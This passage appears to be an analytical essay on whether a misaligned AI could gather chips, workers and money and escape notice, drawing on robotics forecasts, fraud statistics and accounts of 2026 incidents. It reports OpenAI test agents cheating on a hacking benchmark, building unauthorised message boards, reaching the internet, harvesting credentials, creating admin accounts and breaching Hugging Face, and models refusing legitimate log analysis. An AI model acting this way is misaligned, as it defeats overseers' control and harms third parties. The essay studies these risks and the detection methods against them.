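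Sources also disagree about what the robots do. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, 19% to serving or guiding customers, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. That makes about 4,000 in factories and warehouses. TechNode reports that more than 70% were for industrial and commercial use. Part of this gap may come from labelling, since a robot that dances in a shopping centre is arguably in commercial use. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that Counterpoint's count for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September, with most of the latest growth coming from parks, shops and other public places.

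In factories, humanoids mostly carry materials, sort parts and inspect products. These jobs are much easier than replacing a pump in a cramped plant room. The Robot Report notes that humanoids still need to match human dexterity and productivity to fill gaps in the workforce.

Lee doubts that practical humanoid robots are close. A human hand is full of touch sensors, and a human body can work for decades, whereas a robot that needs factory repairs every week for a worn elbow motor isn't worth buying. For most tasks, a simple machine with a person to load and repair it is cheaper. Cotra thinks poor software holds humanoids back more than poor bodies do. If she is right, a better AI could make existing robots much more useful without any new factories.

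Suppose good humanoid robots existed and the world had 100,000 of them, which is roughly plausible for the end of 2026. Reaching 100 million would take about ten doublings.

| How fast the number doubles | Time to reach 100 million |
|---|---|
| Every six years, like the last doubling of all robots | 60 years |
| Every two years | 20 years |
| Every year | 10 years |
| Every year at first, then twice as fast after every three doublings | Just over 5 years |

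Lee expects the move from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable robots to take 10 to 20 years. That pace is fairly close to Forethought's initial rate of one doubling a year or every few years. The larger disagreement is over when somebody will build a humanoid good enough to be worth mass-producing.

### Doing without people

AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone in a world like today's would probably doom itself too. Power stations would have no operators, and nobody would make spare parts or new chips. A very capable AI might be able to learn all this work, but it couldn't be sure it had succeeded without practising. AI Impacts thinks people would notice an AI running a chip factory or its own power grid much more easily than they would notice it hiding its goals. An AI with long-term plans would therefore have good reason to keep people alive.

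One reader complained that the argument does not try to see the problem from the AI's side, and so misses partial solutions. The best-known is a small core that survives the collapse. In one version, the AI has a computer, some solar panels and two remote-controlled robots that collect more chips and panels from empty buildings. Solar panels can work for decades, and the AI could take as long as it liked to rebuild.

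The electricity is manageable. One copy of the model in the earlier example needs about 9 kW with cooling. Solar panels produce perhaps a sixth of their rated power on average, so the copy would need about 140 large panels and enough batteries for the night. But it would also have to repair its own robots with salvaged parts, and eventually learn to make chips, before its equipment wore out. No 2026 model with 2026 robots could plausibly do that. A much better AI might, but its survival would depend on skills it had never tested.

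*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* suggests that robots could build the necessary industry in about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. That is very fast compared with the waits for transformers and turbines, although some of that time is spent in queues, which an AI that controlled the manufacturer could skip. The article also predicts that the robot economy would grow as large as the whole world economy, and acknowledges that this could be difficult to hide.

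Keeping its human workers would be simpler for the AI. Cotra suggests that AIs could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what the AIs need, perhaps in secret. AI Impacts replies that the AI would need everyone with the relevant skills, all over the world, to cooperate, which is much harder than getting a small chosen group to do so.

This reply seems to underestimate ordinary employment. Millions of people already keep the chip and power industries running for pay, without needing to agree on anything else. If an AI secretly gained control of an electricity company, its engineers could go on working the same shifts for the same wages. They would be able to stop work, but would have no reason to unless they found out about the AI.

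The argument that people would notice the AI practising has a similar weakness, because the AI could practise openly, at a chip maker's expense, if the company used it to run a factory. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as soon as AIs can do it, because that would be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation or physical obstacles would delay them by more than a couple of years.

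An AI doesn't need to be self-sufficient to take over, although AI Impacts gives a strong reason to doubt that it would kill everyone before robots can replace them.

Lee expects an AI to need human workers for much longer than Cotra's ten-year forecast suggests. He puts the chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years at less than 10%, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. But he thinks an AI could run a society of willing people, telling them what to do through earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything. He believes this would take tens of millions of people, because someone has to be at each mine and telephone pole.

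The number of workers an AI needs matters because an AI that depends on tens of millions is vulnerable to a widespread refusal to work, while one that depends on a few hundred could manage with a small group it had bribed, threatened or persuaded. Cotra's figure of tens of millions is only a guess for now. She would like somebody to map the whole chain of AI production, count the people it requires and track how fast that number falls.

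## Owners, budgets and bureaucracy

The chips, laboratories and power stations that a misaligned AI would want already belong to somebody, and the owner usually wants them for something else. A cloud company that loses chips to a hidden program has fewer to rent out. A factory that makes parts nobody ordered falls behind on its customers' orders. The owner pays the wages and the electricity bill, often borrows against the equipment, and has to explain disappointing results to lenders or shareholders. Diverting a resource therefore costs its owner money, so the owner has a reason to stop it, as well as the legal right, even without knowing about or believing in AI takeover.

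### The argument from ownership

Robin Hanson, an economics professor, argues in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) that the large organisations supplying AIs usually monitor and test them in great detail, because testing is cheap and the organisations are liable for any damage. If an AI has the wrong goals, he argues, the company and its customers suffer most of the harm, and customers can switch to a competitor's similar AI. Hanson compares the worst failures to military coups, or to managers who steal from a firm's owners, and notes that these don't usually threaten the rest of the world. He would extend liability law, and perhaps require insurance, where a failure could hurt outsiders more than the company.

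Hanson does expect AIs to take something for themselves. Economists use the term "agency rents" for what people gain from doing a job that their employer can't easily check. For example, a manager might fly first class to pointless meetings. Hanson found no support in the economic literature for the worry that these rents would grow as AIs became more intelligent than their owners. That may be because the literature is about people managing other people, who differ much less in intelligence than AIs and their owners would.

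*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* includes an exchange about whether owners would notice an AI's early growth. One side objects that the AI's eventual superintelligence can't explain why its owners would miss this growth. The other answers that ordinary ignorance could explain it, since developers don't know what their models can do before or during training, or for a while afterwards. The objection is good because an AI is weakest against its owner at the start, but an owner who doesn't know what the AI can do may not know what to check.

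In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on institutions. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electricity barely affected productivity figures, because factory owners gained little until they reorganized their plants around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study from August 2024, which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

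Slow adoption would give owners time to see how an AI behaves. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine telling a robot to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owner shuts it down, and nobody puts it in charge of anything important. Financial controls and safety rules would then limit the systems that do earn more responsibility. They say in a guide to their argument on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that many of the limits on an AI's power should lie outside the AI, such as a spending cap, which can work whatever the AI's goals are.

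Owners don't always wait for an AI to perform well before adopting it, though. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, and that controlling it is enough without aligning it. AI companies, at least, have not taken decades to adopt their own products. OpenAI already has its agents do research, and a misaligned AI would find the most chips at a company like OpenAI.

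A record of good behavior also gives little protection against an AI like Cotra's Alex, which behaves well until it can gain more by misbehaving. Employers have a similar problem with people. In the ACFE fraud study, 88% of the background checks that employers had run on future fraudsters found nothing wrong. Fraudsters with more than ten years' service caused a median loss of $200,000, four times as much as those in their first year, presumably because they had more authority and faced fewer questions. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a model's internal workings, though how much this helps depends on how well developers understand what they find.

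### One large purchase

Suppose an AI agent works for a drug company and wants 240 more chips, enough to run about 1,000 copies of the model in the earlier cost example. Renting them would cost about $13 million a year, so assume the company can buy them for a similar amount.

| Step | What people normally do | What the AI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A manager explains what the chips are for and why the existing ones aren't enough | A project that plausibly needs them |
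| Budget | The budget holder approves the cost, and a purchase this large probably goes to a finance director or the board | Money that nobody has a better use for |
| Supplier | Purchasing staff compare offers, and the supplier checks that the company can pay | A supplier with chips to sell |
| Delivery | Technicians sign for the machines, install them and add them to the equipment list | People to unpack and connect them |
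| Invoice | A clerk compares the invoice with the order and the delivery note | Documents that agree |
| Audit | Auditors check a sample of payments, and sometimes go and look at the equipment | Machines that are where the records say they are |

If the AI has invented the project, the budget is probably the AI's biggest problem. The $13 million the company spends on chips can't also fund a clinical trial. The people whose trial lost out will want to know what the chips are for, and they'll expect the project to produce something.

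But the AI may not have to invent anything. If the company needs 240 chips for a real project, everyone in the table can do their job properly and every document can be true. The checks show only that the company agreed to buy the chips, received them and paid the right price. Technical monitoring is needed to find out what the chips are doing three months later.

An AI would find it much harder to get something the company had no use for. In the comments on the newsletter Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers that tried to build an army of robots. Local authorities would want to meet the chief executive and hear what a large factory was for before allowing it. Recruits with the right skills would work out what they were building, and some would report it. On a deserted island, the AI would have to build ports and airports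 first. It could spread the work among small secret workshops, but Lee thought these would produce only small arms.

One reader replied that staff in an Amazon warehouse already pack whatever the software assigns, so an AI that controlled the software could send goods wherever it liked. That seems plausible for goods the warehouse stocks. But this wouldn't give the AI an army, and Lee's argument is convincing for anything as conspicuous as that.

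### When AIs do the approving

Companies divide the steps of a purchase among several people so that a dishonest employee would have to recruit accomplices, any of whom might reveal the plan. If copies of one model write the request, compare the offers and approve the payment, they may share a misaligned goal. Even if they are honest, they may all miss the same mistake. A company could reduce these risks by using models from different developers or by keeping a person at one of the steps.

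That person would need enough time and information to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think that having a human approve every action usually doesn't work, because the human either becomes a "rubber stamp" or slows the company so much that a less careful competitor wins. They prefer methods that don't require approval for most actions, such as regular audits, permissions limited to what an AI's task requires, and automatic stops when a system exceeds a safety limit.

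AI could also improve the checks. It could read every invoice instead of the sample an auditor reads. In an experiment by Acelas and colleagues, the best AI model screened laboratory customers more accurately than people did.

However, a company that replaced its clerks with AI would lose people who might become suspicious. Tips from employees exposed roughly a quarter of the frauds in the ACFE study. Customers and suppliers, who gave almost a third of the tips, might still notice something odd unless they too had left their buying and selling to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI, which would restore some human oversight. Companies will probably decide whether to pay for these jobs based on how often the people doing them find problems.

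### How long fraud lasts

The closest category to a misused purchase in the ACFE data is the billing scheme, in which an employee gets the company to pay for fictitious goods, inflated invoices or personal purchases. Billing schemes made up 21% of cases and typically lasted 14 months, slightly longer than the 12-month median for all frauds. The fraudster's position made a bigger difference to how long a fraud lasted.

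| Fraudster | Median time before detection | Median loss | Loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 8 months | $50,000 | $6,300 |
| Manager | 14 months | $125,000 | $8,900 |
| Owner or executive | 23 months | $475,000 | $20,700 |

If AI agents can evade detection for as long as fraudulent employees do, an agent with a clerk's permissions might go undetected for eight months, and one with a finance director's permissions for almost two years. Both figures come only from frauds that were eventually discovered.

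External auditors checked the accounts at 83% of the organisations, and 80% had an internal audit department. Yet internal audits exposed only 15% of the frauds, and managers' reviews 13%. The examiners blamed a lack of controls for a third of the cases, but in another 19% the main weakness was that somebody had overridden existing controls.

Unannounced checks seem to work better than expected ones. Only 44% of the defrauded organisations carried out surprise audits, and frauds there typically lasted 8 months, compared with 16 months at those that didn't. Frauds typically lasted 12 months at organisations with external audits of their accounts and 15 months at those without. Organisations that carry out surprise audits may also be better run in other ways, which could explain part of the difference.

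The amounts in these cases are tiny by AI standards. A typical billing scheme took about $6,400 a month, whereas renting the four chips needed for one copy of the model would cost about $18,000. A thousand copies would use up the scheme's median loss of $90,000 in two and a half days. The fraud figures suggest that a small foothold could last for a year, but they're much weaker evidence that a large expansion could.

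Many small thefts can still add up. Fraud examiners estimate that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year. If AI agents diverted 5% of what Anthropic spends on computing, they would have about $5.5 million a day, enough to run 150,000 copies. The 5% is an expert guess covering many separate frauds, not an estimate of what a single AI could take. It does suggest that companies can lose a lot of money without finding out where it went.

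### Ninety-three alerts

A fraud at the French bank Société Générale, one of the largest ever discovered at a bank, shows how an owner can receive many warnings without understanding them. In January 2008 the bank lost €4.9 billion on unauthorised market bets by one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel. According to Finextra's *Government report alleges risk and security failures at SocGen*, people thought his trades had exceeded the bank's market value.

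Kerviel's trades set off 93 alerts. *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds* reports that the bank's investigation found staff too ready to accept his explanations. The derivatives exchange Eurex, which had no stake in protecting Kerviel, also alerted the bank to his positions in November 2007, about two months before the bank uncovered the fraud.

Société Générale's inspectors found that staff had mostly followed the required procedures but did not systematically make further checks. The inspectors thought a closer look at the flow of cash might have exposed the fraud. *Reports highlight SG weaknesses* describes another review, by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, which found that the bank's control and support staff had too few resources for the amount of trading. AI companies could have the same problem if they add agents faster than they add people to oversee them.

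Kerviel insisted that his superiors knew about his trades, but they denied it. Mediapart quotes an expert who thought that the growing number of alerts in 2007 made it "barely plausible" that his direct superior knew nothing. If the expert is right, the superior may have tolerated the trades rather than missed them. Kerviel's bonus gave him little reason to stop. IBTimes' *SocGen controls lacked depth* reports that it was €60,000 for 2006, and that he asked for €600,000 for 2007 and received half.

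Kerviel reportedly took only four days of holiday in 2007, and the French finance minister later urged banks to watch for traders who don't take time off. When people go on holiday, somebody else does their work and may find out what they have been doing. In the ACFE study, frauds typically lasted 8 months at organisations that rotated jobs or made holidays compulsory, compared with 12 months elsewhere. The operator of an AI agent could apply a similar check by having another developer's model do the agent's work for a week. A second copy of the same model would be a poor replacement, because it might be misaligned in the same way and conceal what the first had done.

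Kerviel is famous because the checks failed. We rarely hear about traders who were stopped by an early question, so this one case can't show how often owners explain warnings away. It does show that professional controls can produce dozens of alerts without anybody putting them together, even at an organisation with billions of its own money at stake.

### Giving control away

All of this assumes that the owner wants to keep control. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* (2025), an essay that gives its author's view rather than the whole institute's, predicts that people will willingly give AIs control of important systems because it is profitable. In 2016, for example, Google used AI to manage server cooling and cut the energy needed for it by 40%. Such savings soon become normal, and a company that refuses them has higher costs than its competitors.

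The essay imagines two investment firms with equally good AIs. One employs a team to study every trade its AI recommends, while the other makes the trades without review. Once the AIs reliably beat human traders, the second firm makes far more money, because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades each day. Careful firms lose business to careless ones, even if everyone would prefer that all firms checked their AIs' recommendations.

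The example leaves out the choices in between. A firm can limit how much its AI may lose in a day and examine a sample of trades afterwards, without delaying the rest. Regulators can also require all firms to set such limits. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, they introduced new circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too sharply.

Careless companies can also lose their business. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, which had a lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm and the market rewarded safety much less. A misaligned AI that is hiding its goals would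 be more like the social media case, or worse, because its work would look good and there would be no accident to blame on anyone. Competition should therefore do more to remove clumsy AIs than patient ones.

MIRI's essay also describes how an owner could become unwilling to take control back from an AI. If AI helps a hospital go from saving 100 lives a week to saving 200, removing it means letting another 100 patients die each week. The hospital managed without the AI a year earlier, but nobody will see that as a good reason to go back. An ordinary company would lose money instead of lives, and the managers deciding whether to switch off the AI might have bonuses that depend on keeping it running.

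The argument from ownership is weakest when the misaligned AI is profitable. Owners have an incentive to stop whatever costs them money, but the same incentive makes them slow to stop something that earns it. An AI that made its owner a billion dollars a year and quietly used 1% of the chips for itself could be a very good investment until it was too late to stop it. Hanson's remedy of extending liability would help if the owner expected to be around to pay, but after a successful takeover there might be no court left to order the payment.

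### Owning the chips without controlling them

An owner can also lose control without deciding to give it up. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, describe how a government could keep its legal powers over a computing system, and may even own the hardware, but no longer be able to make the system obey an order to stop a program. They write about civilian control of military computing, but say the problem applies to other regulators too.

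In a simple model worked through by hand, five AI agents each have a narrow job, such as scheduling or security, and four different offices have each approved one emergency power for a sensible reason. Starting from normal conditions, no agent acting alone can defeat a lawful order to stop. But of the 31 groups the agents can form, counting each agent as a group of one, 10 can get the stopped program running again. Of the 16 possible combinations of the emergency powers, 7 make this possible. Each dangerous pair of powers comes from two different offices, so an office that reviewed only its own approval would find nothing wrong.

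The agents in the model have no plans or goals, so control can fail simply because nobody checked how their permissions would work together. The owner might not find out until an order to stop failed. Sahoo and Shenk wrote no code and ran no experiment, and they built the model to study this kind of failure, so the figure of 10 out of 31 can't be used to estimate how common it is in real data centres. Companies still need to review their AI agents and the agents' permissions as a group, much as a finance department looks at several managers' spending together in ordinary purchasing.

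Sahoo and Shenk also apply an old accounting rule to AI agents, the one that stops clerks from approving their own invoices. If the agent that creates the conditions for an action can't also request the action, more agents have to be involved before anything goes wrong. As in accounting, the rule helps but doesn't make the system safe by itself.

### Delay on both sides

Suppose an AI needs five large purchases, each depending on the last, and the company takes six weeks to approve each one. The approvals would take 30 weeks in total, which is still less than the 12 months a typical fraud lasts, so the delay might not be enough to save the company. The five separate requests may help more, since each gives a budget holder, supplier or disappointed colleague another chance to ask a question. If AIs approved each request within a day, the approvals would take at most five days, and some of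 those people would never see the requests.

Bureaucracy also slows the people trying to stop the AI. An engineer who suspects a problem has to persuade a manager, who may need to persuade a director. Lawyers will want to know whether switching off the system would break contracts with customers. Somebody will ask for more evidence, perhaps rightly, because false alarms are expensive.

MIRI's essay gives a historical example of how hard it is to switch off something people depend on. When Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the whole country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover settled for asking people to dim their lights for one minute. An emergency would be a much stronger reason than a tribute, but people would first have to agree that there was one, and a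 company whose profits depended on the AI would have a strong incentive to doubt it.

Companies will probably automate purchasing long before they automate the decision to shut down a profitable AI system. They buy things thousands of times a year and save money by doing it faster, whereas they rarely shut down an important AI, and managers will want to discuss it first. The delays that slow a misaligned AI are therefore likely to shrink sooner than those that slow the people trying to stop it.

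## Whether people would notice

Someone has to know that an AI is misbehaving before anyone can argue about shutting it down. "Someone would notice" can mean four things: the AI's activity leaves a trace, such as a log entry; software detects the trace and sends an alert; a person reads the alert or finds the trace without one; or someone able to respond understands what the trace means. The time to notice ends only at the fourth, because a person can read a correct alert and wrongly dismiss it as harmless.

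The best test so far is OpenAI's trouble with its agents between May and July 2026, because the company has published enough dates to follow all four.

### Sixty-eight days

OpenAI trained and tested the agents in closed-off workspaces. It intended most of them to work separately and many to have no internet access, but they could install software from a service inside the company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how this service became an unplanned message board. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking other agents for it. Others found the note and left their own.

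By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet without permission. Around that time, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some of this internet access.

On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and found that the agents were using an improvised message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the test.

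The agents used the service so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. Another alert followed, and on 5 July responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had started a new message board.

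On 11 July the agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI found out only after an alert on 19 July about unusual activity in its own systems, which led its staff to halt the test.

| Date | What happened | Days since the first message |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message | 0 |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and a team sees some of the activity at about this time | 14 |
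| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the message board, but testing continues | 46 |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that the service has been taken over | 54 |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 60 |
| 19 July | An alert leads staff to halt the test | 68 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion | 69 |

The halt came 68 days after the first message, 54 days after the agents reached the internet and 22 days after the June alert. Agents had written a stray file to the same service as early as 20 April, 90 days before the halt, but that file was not a message.

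The fairest figure for the time to notice seems to be 68 days, because nobody who saw the behaviour earlier treated it as a reason to stop the agents. One could argue for a shorter time, since somebody had seen the behaviour after 14 days and the staff on call knew a lot about it after 46.

### Why the alerts were not enough

The agents left many traces. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, to review part of the incident. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that the reviewers identified 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the message board. The agents also wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and some described the group as a "swarm".

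The alerts worked too, but each one identified only a symptom, such as strange network traffic or a crashed service, and the staff had to find the cause. Software that judges every action separately can miss a plan that becomes clear only over hundreds of steps. OpenAI later said it had added monitoring of an agent's whole sequence of actions. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor, told Scientific American (*The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*) that such monitoring should be standard, and was surprised that OpenAI did not already have it.

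The staff on call on 27 June almost understood what was happening. They knew which test was responsible and that the agents were communicating through a channel nobody had given them. But the test was of hacking, and OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do, so the staff probably expected signs of hacking. More alerts won't change anybody's mind when an innocent explanation covers almost anything an agent might do. Something similar happened at first to the developers of ROME, and to the bank that received dozens of alerts about Jérôme Kerviel.

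The people who knew about the message board also don't seem to have told the leaders of the July response. One team had seen it in May and the staff on call had found it in June, but OpenAI says its existence was not apparent to those leaders. They repaired the compromised server and reported the weakness to the company that made the software. This was sensible, but it left the agents free to look for another weakness.

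A rough calculation shows how much understanding matters. Suppose an AI leaves one important trace a week. There is a 50% chance that the trace sets off an alert, a 50% chance that somebody reads the alert properly, and a 20% chance that the reader understands it. The chance of noticing in any one week is then

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05,

so noticing takes 20 weeks on average. A perfect alarm system would cut this to 10 weeks. Keeping the same alarms but raising the chance of understanding to 80% would cut it to five. These numbers are invented, and the calculation is probably too optimistic in one respect, because a team that has explained away one alert will tend to explain away the next one too.

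OpenAI is now writing rules on which signs of misalignment staff must report, how serious each one is, and who may decide to pause or end a test. Such rules could have helped in May and June, when people already had the technical means to see the agents.

### The day of the halt

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, the agents kept expanding their access. OpenAI's timeline shows that they read 956 stored secrets, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that these included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. At 16:48 an agent created an administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later.

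After OpenAI had understood the problem and decided to act, it took ten days to find every copy on its own machines. On 20 July the responders disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 23 July they had reported that all work by this family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they shut down one more version, which had been in light use.

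### What Hugging Face saw

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion without help from OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses AI to sort security records and look for connections between them. When the company published this account on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it but not which model the agent used.

The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including the preparations. Most of the actions failed, which made the attack noisy, but Hugging Face found that the noise also helped hide the successful attempts because staff had to connect thousands of minor events across several systems.

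The break-in also happened over a weekend. *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, by the security company Kaspersky, judges that the detection system worked but failed to get people's attention, and that nobody reacted to several days of blocked attempts. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. That speed could matter, because the agents went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

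To understand the attack, Hugging Face used AI models to work through the records in hours instead of days. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the team first tried Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because the records looked like an attack. The team then switched to an open Chinese model that it could run itself.

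Neither company could see the whole incident. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found some Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left behind and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the break-in when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled the credentials.

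Without that exchange, Hugging Face might have spent much longer looking for a human criminal or a foreign government. Noticing an intruder quickly is much less useful if the victim then blames the wrong one. Schneier says the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis.

### Agents that were trying to pass a test

The agents were trying to pass tests, not to seize power. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks on the message board. According to METR and Redwood Research, the agents had already worked out how to produce answers without solving the tasks properly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, because they expected the scoring to penalise them for cheating. But OpenAI's version of the test did not check for this kind of cheating,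 so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Forlini that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It only simulated the destructive commands it tried on the company's cloud systems. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American that the agent had not gone rogue, because it had cheated to do what it was asked. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, but not if the word implies malicious goals.

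The incident shows agents seeking access and credentials as a means to a very modest goal, so it is not evidence that current agents want to rule anybody. Some of them stopped working on their own tasks and looked for things that might be useful to the group. This is close to what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. But OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some similar behaviour, so the agents may partly have been repeating what had worked before.

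The agents worked hard to hide their cheating from the scoring system, and even tried to alter records of what they had done, but they had no long-term plan that depended on OpenAI's staff not finding out. An AI with such a plan would have more reason to avoid attention, and might go unnoticed for longer than 68 days. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

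However, the incident happened in a research environment with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. The company believes its production systems would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. That is plausible, but OpenAI reached this view after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

### Compared with human intruders

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that the intruders in its 2024 investigations went undetected for a median of 11 days. The median was 10 days when the victims found the intruders themselves and 26 days when an outside organisation told them.

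Hugging Face's two and a half days is fast by comparison. OpenAI's 68 days is much longer, but it is counted from a note asking for a file, which few security teams would call a break-in. The agents gained administrator-level control of the software service on 26 June. Responders discovered this nine days later, on 5 July, which is an ordinary delay for intrusions by humans.

OpenAI detected the server break-in about as quickly as a typical company would. It took much longer to realise that its own agents' behaviour was the problem and that repairing the server would not solve it. Security teams have decades of practice with break-ins but hardly any with misbehaving AI agents.

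### A wiki, a health portal and a police tip

Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had been using another site as a message board: DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. According to Willison's timeline, agents began posting lists of links there on 24 May, and a moderator began cleaning up on 2 June. In the week from 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits, or one every 47 seconds. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages, they made backup copies.

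The moderator saw the traces within nine days and kept reading them almost every evening, but took them for spam. Business Today (2026) reports that deleting the pages one by one took tens of hours over six weeks. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but a spammer could have chosen those names too.

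The edits to the wiki stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst in early July. The researchers who later investigated found that the activity had ended abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and concluded that employees had probably found the agents and shut them down. OpenAI has not said when it learned about the wiki. If the researchers are right, some OpenAI staff knew that agents were building unauthorised message boards five days before their colleagues on call let the ExploitGym test continue.

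The public found out in September. A group that included the head of Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, found the edits in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents, and shared its report with Reuters. By then the first posts were three months old.

News of two other incidents in 2026 took months to reach the people affected. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website in Philadelphia, where it was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

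The wiki moderator and the police website both received direct evidence of an AI agent doing something its developer had not intended, but the evidence looked like the junk that websites get every day. Only the developers could easily have checked where it came from, and they had less to lose than the victims if nobody checked.

Nolan notes that European law requires makers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the wiki case but would not say when. No American law required OpenAI to disclose it.

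Once people knew what to look for, they quickly found more. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding one site after another, starting within hours of the wiki report. Some traces were small, such as the fewer than 30 edits that agents made between May and July on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, according to Fortune (2026). Other agents requested a single page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, which was recorded in a publicly readable log. These traces had been public for weeks or months. A researcher warned Reuters that all the estimates were incomplete and that "we have no idea how much is out there."

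### Watching from outside

If developers are slow to tell anyone, outsiders could try to detect misbehaving AIs for themselves. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, studied how far this is possible, mainly with public information. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and human rights investigations, and identified 12 kinds of trace. These range from leaked access keys and purchasing records to activity at a pace that no person could keep up. They rank three approaches highest:

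- Collecting conversations with AI systems that users have posted online, and looking for deception or other worrying behaviour. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has already documented hundreds of incidents this way.
- Looking for unexpected connections between computers, which could mean that an AI is copying itself or using machines it shouldn't. The researchers are most interested in traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models.
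- Comparing what an AI tells its operators with what it actually does.

These methods would probably have done little to expose the ExploitGym agents early. The agents were in an internal test, so there were no customers to post their conversations. They were running inside OpenAI, where heavy use of OpenAI's models is normal. Only OpenAI had the full records of what the agents wrote and did. The study rates the feasibility of spotting unexpected connections as low unless regulators can access private data.

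Bollinger and colleagues don't think public information alone can reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because many of the most useful traces are in private logs. An AI running entirely on local machines would leave even less for outsiders to find. The researchers see public monitoring as a supplement that could justify asking companies and regulators for more information.

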